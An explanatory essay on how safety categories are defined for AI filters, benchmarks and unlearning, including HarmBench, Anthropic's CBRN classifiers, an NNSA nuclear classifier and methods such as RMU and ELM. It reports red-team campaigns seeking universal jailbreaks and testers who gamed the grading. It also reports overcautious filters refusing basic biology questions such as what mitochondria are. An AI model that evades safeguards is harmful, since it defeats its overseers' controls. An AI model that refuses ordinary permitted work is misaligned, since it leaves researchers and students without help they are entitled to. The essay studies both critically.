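Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern in nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence related to another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

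Neither experiment gave the models a 300-line definition. A definition that long might reduce shared errors by leaving less to the models' own assumptions, but written criteria don't seem to remove the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models that scored work against written rubrics agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Possible reasons include the models reading the rubrics too literally and the human raters following conventions that weren't in the rubrics. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

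Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models mainly to find gaps, not simply to decide each case by vote. Errors the models share make that search less thorough, but every gap it finds is still worth fixing. Their proposal to use the models' labels as golden labels for training and testing other classifiers is riskier, because those classifiers would learn any shared mistake and still pass the test.

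### How HarmBench's categories spread

Many companies have no constitution and take their categories from a public benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to compare ways of attacking AI models and ways of making them refuse. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of them then used the summary as a guide to write requests that they judged to violate laws or widely held norms. The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, including "Illegal Activities", "Harassment & Bullying" and "General Harm".

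HarmBench lists types of behaviour under each heading but gives no rules for borderline cases. It puts encouraging self-harm under harassment, but encouraging suicide under illegal activities. The annotators who did not count piracy as a crime broke Cisco's rules, but HarmBench also has separate headings for copyright violations and illegal activities.

This hardly matters for HarmBench's original purpose, because a model's overall failure rate is the same whichever heading a request comes under. HarmBench's creators put much more work into the criteria for deciding whether a model had carried out a request. They developed these criteria over several months, often adding a point when they met a case the earlier version did not cover.

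The missing boundaries matter when someone uses the headings as definitions. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the HarmBench conversations under six definitions of non-violent crime, four from published taxonomies and two from Cisco. The labels from any two definitions differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, depending on the pair. For hate speech, which is easier to define in a sentence, the range across all sources was only 3 to 20 per 1,000. Testing a non-violent crime filter on HarmBench would require combining several of its headings, and according to Berlin and Swanda, the right combination would be different for each published taxonomy.

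Testing tools have spread HarmBench's category headings much further. Promptfoo, a free program for testing AI applications, lets developers choose among HarmBench's seven categories, one of which is called simply "harmful". According to Promptfoo's *HarmBench Plugin* page, the tool's separate generator of harmful prompts is partly based on HarmBench's classifications, so they can shape new tests that contain none of HarmBench's own requests. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the technology into its platform for AI agents. It said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools. Garak, another free testing tool, also uses HarmBench requests.

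Researchers also use the benchmark. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Stanford leaderboard meant to standardise safety evaluation, and Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page takes its results for 81 models from that leaderboard. The leaderboard sends each request directly, without the original benchmark's attack methods, and grades the replies with a different classifier, so two HarmBench scores can measure different things.

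Cisco has relied on HarmBench too. In early 2025 its researchers tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 50 of the benchmark's requests and reported that it blocked none, which Fortune (2025) described as failing "every single test". Cisco also published results by category, which, unlike the total, depended on how HarmBench had sorted the requests.

HarmBench's shortcomings are common among safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that only 72 documented their blind spots. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most of the other 22 relied on their authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

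### What the expert no longer reads

Cisco is moving its whole safety taxonomy to constitutions. It says the subject-matter expert now only has to decide what a category should mean. The expert sets the intent and scope, then reviews the patches that AI proposes. This gives experts more direct control in one respect, because they can change a definition in plain language without waiting for an engineer.

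Reviewing patches requires knowledge of the harm. Most of the suggestions for the harassment constitution were on target, but a minority conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that some suggestions still mislead reviewers. Reviewers, like annotators, can't remember all 300 lines, so they depend on AI to notice conflicts.

The harassment constitution had a good start because it was built on the review team's workbook, which people had developed by labelling cases. For a new category, Cisco's software copies the official definition and generates the remaining sections. Without a workbook, the first exceptions will come from the model unless the expert thinks of them.

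The expert no longer labels conversations one by one. This saves tedious and sometimes upsetting work, but people often discover what they mean by a category while labelling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift". Developers grading language models' output kept revising their criteria as they read. Cisco's expert will mostly see conversations that the models disagreed about or that prompted a complaint. Berlin and Swanda concede that disagreement alone may never reveal some rare cases, and suggest other ways of sampling.

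As a quick check, the expert could label a random sample of the conversations on which all the models agreed. If the models were wrong on 5% of these conversations, a sample of 60 would contain at least one error about 95% of the time. For a rare harm, most of the sample should come from conversations that a broader filter had flagged.

Outside specialists can't do this checking for Cisco, because the company has not published the constitutions. Berlin and Swanda withheld them because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and examples that people could misuse. Cisco says its classifier can cite the rule behind each flag, and that customers will soon be able to ask an AI assistant about the definitions. That would help a customer find out why the system blocked a conversation, but a historian still couldn't read the hate speech rules to check whether they now cover genocide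 denial.

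## Filters for biological and nuclear weapons questions

Rules about weapons would be hard for outsiders to check even if companies published them. Few people know which facts a would-be weapon-maker lacks, and some of them work for governments and must keep that knowledge secret. AI companies still need such rules, because their models can now explain enough science to help someone who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

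### From a list of topics to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built for this purpose. The main worry was a person without scientific training who uses a model as a tutor. Such a person would need reliable, detailed answers to nearly all of a long series of questions, so a single leaked fact matters less than a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on almost every question in a field.

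The method starts with a constitution, which for chemical weapons lists harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model with no training in refusing requests then writes questions on all these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords the examples, and disguises some of them in the ways attackers do. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and train two classifiers on all of this. One reads the user's message, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

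Cisco gives its constitutions to a model as a prompt, whereas Anthropic has to retrain its classifiers for each new rule. The retraining seems to be worth the extra work. When Sharma and colleagues gave a larger model the same job with only a prompt, it blocked fewer attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run.

Specialists influenced these classifiers only indirectly, because a model wrote the training examples. Sharma and colleagues credit three of the paper's roughly forty authors with "domain expertise around harm areas". If the specialists leave a dangerous topic off the list of harmful topics, the model will probably write no examples of it, and the classifiers may never learn to recognise it.

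### What the filters refuse

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype filter. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports answered all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and it is much easier to make a filter robust if it can refuse that much.

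Later versions refused far less.

| Version | Subject | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | CBRN weapons | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, 2025 | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% wrongly refused |
| Improved version, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without it |
| Successor, 2026 | CBRN weapons | 0.05% flagged |

Much of the 2025 improvement came from a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. The chemical weapons version stopped 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger among questions about chemistry.

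Further testing exposed gaps in this system. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that judges each answer together with the question, because some answers are impossible to interpret alone. In tests by human attackers, the new classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the older pair, but it used about 50% more computation.

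The filter screens in two stages to reduce computation, much as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm. The first stage is a simple formula that reuses calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The final system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as its first version. It uses about 27 times less than the older pair, which needed less computation than that first version.

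The 0.05% in the table comes from a trial on real traffic and counts every flag, right or wrong, so the rate of wrongful flags could be lower. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got the final system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Experts working outside the reward programme defeated an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

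### Grading answers without an expert

Evading a filter can make a model less accurate, which gives the public some protection from beginners who get past one. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two evasion methods, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A trained scientist might notice the mistakes, but a beginner probably would not.

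The company has a similar problem when it tests the filter, because someone has to judge whether an answer that got through was dangerous. In these experiments, language models did most of the grading. They made checklists from the answers of a model without safeguards, then counted how many points were covered by the answer each tester obtained. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading. Some obtained very long answers, which scored points without being of much practical use. The checklists were also poor at separating background knowledge from information that someone could act on, the distinction an expert would be there to make.

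It is also hard to tell from a checklist which question matters most. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In practice, an attacker might find the answers to nine of them in a library and be stuck on the tenth. A filter that blocked those nine questions but missed the tenth would score 90% and do little to stop the attacker. The crucial question may also look dull to anyone who has not done the work, including the person who writes the constitution.

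Experts can also misjudge which topics are dangerous. A specialist who approves a topic that later contributes to a disaster will be blamed much more than one whose restriction inconveniences a thousand students, so specialists face some pressure to overstate the danger. They may also disagree because they know different parts of a problem. One may know what a technique could lead to, while another knows that undergraduates routinely learn it.

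### Secrets from the nuclear laboratories

Much of the expertise on nuclear weapons is inside the US government. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators that help separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it and turn it into a classifier.

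The agency could not share classified information, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial test prompts from examples that the agency supplied, and officials checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. The two sides repeated this process to refine the classifier.

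Anthropic reports that its classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80.

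That uncertainty matters because worrying conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were worrying and the actual false alarm rate were 1%, which the test can't rule out, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

When Anthropic began monitoring a share of real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A further step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, although their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations, but the detection and error rates it reports come from the artificial test.

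Artificial prompts can show that the company understood the indicators as the officials meant them, but not that the indicators cover the whole danger. If a fact was too secret for the list, the engineers could not build it into the classifier or deliberately test for it. A high score would not reveal the omission, and an official who noticed it might not be free to explain it. Outside researchers can't look for it either, because a public definition detailed enough to check could also show a weapon-maker what to ask about.

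Officials can partly get around secrecy by checking individual results, because they can mark a label as wrong without giving the reason. Enough of these corrections could teach a classifier something that nobody was allowed to write in its rules. The officials therefore contributed more than a definition, and a company that received only the list would go without their corrections.

### Biologists who could not get an answer

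In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with almost all questions about biology blocked. When a classifier fired, the system sent the question to an older, less capable model. Silicon Canals reports that journalists triggered the switch by asking what mitochondria are and by asking about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the classifier was firing at the very start of new sessions in Anthropic's programming tool.

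Anthropic had expected this. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's assessments had found the model could give a malicious user significant help, and that a very broad filter let everyone else use the model weeks or months sooner. The filter covered a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless.

Over the following weeks the company rewrote the constitution, described harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the older model fell by about 85%. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the blocking had by then become a running joke and had stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

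The 85% figure is good evidence that the original rule was much too broad, but it measures only how often the filter fired. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content and dual-use content, which could serve good or bad ends, but it gives no rate.

Professional biologists gained less from the rewrite than students and patients did. The system still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older model, so professionals could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. Anthropic's example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, shows why it is hard to decide which questions to filter. A pharmacologist and a biosecurity specialist could both fully understand that work and still disagree about whether a model should help with it.

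In September 2026, the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked AI models how a soap-like substance breaks open human cells. Breaking these cells open helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples before they look for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). The older Claude Opus 5 and four models that anyone can download answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded Opus 5's answers at 75% and the downloadable models' answers between 60% and 85%.

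Constantinides had found the filters erratic before. In one week, an earlier Opus model refused to answer questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Such a filter frustrates researchers and doesn't clearly make anyone safer.

The experiment also raises the wider objection that blocking one company's model achieves little when people can use another. The objection is plainly right for this question but weaker for dangerous work, because a harmless question can't show whether the downloadable models would match Fable 5 on the tasks that worry Anthropic.

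Low average refusal rates can hide these complaints because few people ask about such subjects. Wybitul (2025) estimates in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that about 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. If all the flags in Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% were for those queries, the filter would stop about 6% of them, or one in 17. A virologist who asked 20 questions a day would then be blocked about once a day.

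### Checking who is asking

Better-worded definitions can't remove all these errors when the text of a question doesn't show whether the person asking means harm. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer has good reason to ask it, but someone with bad intentions could use the same words. A system that has only the text will either refuse the vaccine designer or help the person with bad intentions. Users can explain why they are asking, but anyone can invent an explanation. People can also break a forbidden question into smaller ones that each look ordinary.

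Wybitul therefore proposes to make some answers depend on evidence from outside the conversation. Experts would divide a field into categories and decide what proof each one requires. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. A laboratory protocol of moderate risk might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and the most sensitive topics might require a biosafety certificate. If a user lacked the required proof, the system could refuse and tell them which check to complete. In doubtful cases it could answer but keep a closer record.

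In May 2025 Anthropic said that it exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The company's most capable model for biology research is available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

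The case for verification is strongest where a company already refuses everyone. Wybitul argues that researchers can only gain if the company asks for proof only on questions it would otherwise block, because anyone who doesn't want to supply it is no worse off. But the safety of this approach depends on keeping impostors out, because someone with a stolen or fake credential would get answers that the old system refused to everyone. Restricting topics that are open now is harder to justify, since it adds a burden for legitimate users. Wybitul thinks the restriction is still justified for pathogen biology, because even a crude system that demanded proof for every question about pathogens would affect fewer than one query in a hundred.

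In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases that test the idea. It had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026). Some accounts had routed their traffic through the United States to hide their location, according to *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* (Tom's Hardware). An identity check could have made their location harder to hide.

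But these users were scientists, and at least some of them might have held the certificates that Wybitul suggests. Anthropic could not establish whether they had criminal aims, according to Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. A credential shows who somebody is and what training they have, but it is much weaker evidence of what they want. Verification probably does more to stop amateurs than states, because a government weapons programme can supply its employees with genuine papers.

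It also doesn't solve the problem of defining the restricted categories. A classifier still has to recognise that a question belongs to one, and it will make mistakes. Experts have to split each field into pieces and rate them, and Wybitul concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that ordinary research needs. A company could instead try to remove the knowledge from the model, but then verified researchers would lose it as well.

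Honest researchers face other problems. A system that links real names to questions about pathogens creates a record that a government could demand or a thief could steal. Certificates that are routine in one country may not exist in another, so a good laboratory in a poorer country could fail a check that a mediocre one elsewhere passes. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases, which would need funding and would bring back individual expert judgment, this time about people and institutions.

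For now, the companies decide most of this themselves. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's account of the five cases, Gounder (2026) points out that Anthropic blocked the scientists voluntarily and that no legal safeguards exist against such use. Another company could judge the same conversations differently and leave the accounts open.

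## Choosing what a model should not know: word lists, expert questions and prompts

A filter for weapons questions leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a successful jailbreak can still reach it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also run it without the filter. Some researchers have therefore tried to produce models that lack the knowledge. They can leave certain texts out of the training data or change a finished model to remove chosen knowledge, which they call unlearning. Either way, somebody has to specify what the model should not know, and any mistake in the specification affects what the model knows.

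### A word list made for search suggestions

C4 is a collection of web pages that researchers used around 2020 to train language models such as T5. Its creators took a web crawl from April 2019 and discarded every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggested completions.

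An overly broad list does little damage there, because people can still type the word themselves. In C4, a single listed word was enough to remove a whole page, so longer pages were more likely to be removed. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but these held 21% of the text. The average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages, most of those that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither. The list also removed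 discussions of same-sex marriage.

The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These are rough estimates from a statistical model that had learned dialects from tweets and census data. The method may have produced some of the gap, because a reclaimed slur could both make a page look like African American English and trigger the list. Pages in African American English would have been scarce even without the list, at about 0.11% of the final collection instead of 0.07%.

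Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build such collections. They pointed out that hateful text may contain no listed word, and that how offensive a word is depends partly on who uses it.

### Questions written by specialists

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used much more expertise to specify what a model should not know. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants in these fields first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The set cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question.

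To avoid giving attackers a guide, the specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to the most dangerous facts, such as earlier research that a weapon-maker would build on, or one component of a larger method. If an expert flagged a question as too sensitive, it was removed at once. For biology and chemistry, two more experts reviewed every question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls.

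The method works only if a model that can't answer the public questions also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had removed from the public set as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the removed ones. But the comparison can't reveal a danger that none of the specialists thought of, because the same project produced both sets.

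The specialists also had to decide how to treat knowledge with good uses. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, so that nobody would remove it from a model. But 228 of the biology questions, or 18%, concern viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but believe that wide access to this information would do the public little good and could do harm. A gene therapist might well disagree. A developer who uses WMDP adopts the specialists' judgments, including this one, perhaps without noticing.

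Researchers still use the questions. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tests an unlearning method on them and combines the biology and computer security scores into one number. A method that scores well removes what specialists considered dangerous in early 2024.

### How RMU removes a subject

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains on texts about the same subjects as the questions, not on the questions themselves, so that a model has to lose knowledge of the subject and not just the answers. For biology, these texts were the scientific papers the questions were based on. For computer security, experts wrote the questions, but a keyword search and a language model were used to select the texts. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "firewall bypass". They then had a language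 model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed hacking content and kept those that scored at least 9.

As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to predict the next word. RMU changes the model to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible:

forget loss = average of ‖M_new(x) − c·u‖² over the texts to forget

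retain loss = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over ordinary texts

total = forget loss + α × retain loss

M_new(x) and M_old(x) are the activations of the changed and original models at one layer when they process the text x. The double bars with the superscript 2 denote squared distance. In the forget loss, u is a random direction and c is a number that sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The loss is small when a dangerous text produces activations close to c·u, which the later layers can't use because they are unrelated to the text. The retain loss is small when ordinary texts produce nearly the same activations in both models.

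The number α sets the weight of the second penalty, and was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. At that setting, an average squared change of 0.01 on ordinary text adds as much to the total penalty as a squared distance of 12 on dangerous text, so the training strongly protects whatever the ordinary texts contain.

An earlier version of RMU used prompts to choose the direction in which to push the model's activations. The researchers told the model that it was a novice at, for example, "bioterrorism", then that it was an expert, and pushed its activations from the expert's towards the novice's. Further tests showed that only the size of the push mattered, so they replaced the prompts with a random direction. The two collections of text therefore determine what RMU removes. Li and colleagues had warned that misspecifying the knowledge to unlearn would delete too little or too much.

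RMU removed too much knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model's overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, no better than guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%.

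The ordinary texts came from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless biology papers, but RMU worked better when the ordinary texts were very different from the dangerous ones. Similar texts could teach the model the dangerous subject again. The retain loss therefore did little to protect the model's knowledge of virology. The researchers did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

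### A target named in a prompt

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, returned to the contrast between a novice and an expert. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses it to change the words a model predicts instead of its activations. The developer names the subject in two short prefixes, such as "As an expert in bioweapons:" and "As a novice in bioweapons:". The model's own predictions after each prefix then show which words it associates with knowing the subject. The new probability of each possible next word is

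P_erased(x) ∝ P(x) × ( P(x | c₊) / P(x | c₋) )^η

Here x is the next word and P(x) is the probability the original model gives it after the text so far. P(x | c₊) is its probability when the novice prefix comes first, and P(x | c₋) is its probability when the expert prefix comes first. The exponent η sets the strength of the change, and nothing changes when η is 0. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

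Suppose the subject is Harry Potter, which the researchers also erased, and the text so far is "Harry's owl is called". To keep the sums short, we assume that only two next words are possible and that η is 1.

| | "Hedwig" | "Max" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, P(x) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After the novice prefix | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| After the expert prefix | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.33 | 7 |
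| P(x) times that ratio | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The probability of the right answer drops from 80% to 16%. With η set to 2, it would drop to about 1%. A word that novices and experts are equally likely to use has a ratio of 1, so only the scaling changes its probability. ELM then trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the prefixes.

The formula lowers the probability of any word to which the model assigns a higher probability for an expert than for a novice, so it affects more than dangerous knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about bioweapons probably knows little virology either, so an ordinary technical term from a vaccine laboratory may get a low ratio too. Nobody wrote a rule against vaccine terms, and a reviewer couldn't tell from reading the two prefixes how the model treats those terms.

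ELM therefore needs texts covering what the model should still know as well as texts covering what it should forget. When Gandikota and colleagues left out the part of the training that protects other knowledge, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell to 23.6%, slightly worse than guessing. They took the texts on what to forget from the WMDP collection, using 5,000 passages for biology and 1,000 for computer security, and measured success with the WMDP questions. A developer can name any subject in a few words, but these experiments still relied on specialists' work for the test questions and, at least for biology, for finding the training texts.

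| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |

ELM and RMU are about equally good on Zephyr-7B, the model for which RMU's developers had chosen settings. ELM is clearly better on the Llama model, although more careful settings might have helped RMU there. Zephyr-7B wrote more fluently about the erased subjects after ELM than after RMU, but RMU did better by the same measure on the Llama model. Both methods slightly lowered accuracy on harmless subjects close to the erased ones.

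Fluent answers can hide the damage done by erasing a subject from a model. Gandikota and colleagues tested an ELM model with a question about how differences between two families of viruses affect their use in developing vaccines. The output included "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and a remark that the matter sounded too dangerous to pursue. A beginner might believe the sentence about alphaviruses, whereas RMU can produce obvious gibberish on an erased subject, which at least alerts the reader.

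### Harmless uses of the same idea

The virology scores show that a model can get worse at a neighbouring subject. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tested a harder problem, whether a model can lose the harmful uses of an idea and keep the harmless ones. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of examples, each with a harmful and a harmless use of the same idea. The pairs cover 68 ideas, such as encryption and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

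GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers. GPT-5 then named the idea behind each one and wrote a harmless counterpart. Two master's students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, supervised the work and merged narrow ideas into broader ones. The students agreed well with each other, but nobody with a background in fraud or disinformation appears to have set the boundary between harmful and harmless content in those areas.

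Kale and Harris first trained models on both kinds of example, so that there was something to remove, and then applied four unlearning methods. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers to harmless questions for helpfulness and the answers to harmful questions for harmfulness. The difference between the two scores is the "separation". The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
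|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of example | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Both, then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Both, then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Harmless examples plus refusals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Harmless examples only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the harmful examples, made the model safe largely because it left the model useless for other tasks too. RMU had the best separation of the four methods on this model, but only half that of a model never trained on the harmful examples. Refusal training also beat every unlearning method, although it doesn't aim to remove any knowledge and a jailbreak may bypass it.

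The distinction may be easier to draw in larger models. RMU's separation rose from 0.26 on the smallest of three Qwen models to 0.53 on the largest. But the model affected which ideas separated well more than the method did. "Automation" was among the best three ideas for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, and among the worst three for all four on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a boundary that worked in one model will work in another.

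These results concern moderate harms, because Kale and Harris excluded ideas such as bioterrorism that they considered inherently malicious. Their test questions also closely resembled the training examples, and they did not test ELM. For the worst weapons, a developer may accept more damage to harmless uses than these scores suggest.

### Leaving it out from the start

The model that never saw the harmful examples did best, which supports filtering the training data. Filtering may also be harder to undo. When Li and colleagues applied an early version of RMU and then trained the model further on the hacking texts, its WMDP score recovered. They concluded that RMU could not protect a model whose weights anyone can download. They also doubted filtering, since an attacker could train a filtered model on the missing texts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is more hopeful and argues that filtering can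 make such models resistant to tampering.

A filter for a subject has to recognise it in more than one kind of writing. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* contains prompts for a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a graduate lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping the technical content. A filter that recognised only journal articles could miss the same facts in lecture notes.

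Filtering whole documents also discards any harmless knowledge they contain. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this in image generators by training on everything but storing restricted knowledge in a separate part of the network. A language model splits each caption into a restricted half and a shared half, so "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand". The separate part learns from the restricted half, and another part learns from the shared half. After training, the developers remove the restricted part and keep what the rest has learned about sand, shadows and dark metal.

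They tested this on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, with 11 restricted categories. Six were meant to be unsafe, including weapons and images of children, and five were harmless and tested whether the method could isolate anything. A model labelled the collection and placed about 38% of it in at least one category.

| Training | Drew the restricted thing when asked | Quality score on safe requests (DPG-Bench) |
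|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.4% | 84.2 |
| Safe images only | 5.9% | 79.3 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 82.3 |

Pristine recovered about 61% of the quality that filtering lost on this score, but only about 29% on a second score. It also drew restricted things more than twice as often as the filtered model. That trade-off may be acceptable when the restricted thing is a copyrighted cartoon character, but not when it is more harmful.

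The developers must list the restricted categories before training, and a language model then divides each caption accordingly. The list can miss harms that come from combinations. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, give the example of a child drinking beer, where neither "child" nor "beer" is harmful by itself. They propose a way to unlearn such combinations in a finished image model, though somebody still has to think of the combination.

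### When the boundary is in the weights

A platform can correct a policy prompt by editing a sentence. Anthropic could narrow its biology filter within weeks without changing the main model. A developer correcting an unlearned model has to return to the original and repeat the unlearning with different texts. That need not take much compute, since Li and colleagues tried RMU with only 150 to 500 training steps. Correcting a training-data filter may mean training the whole model again. With Pristine, the developers could put the removed part back, but that would restore every restricted category.

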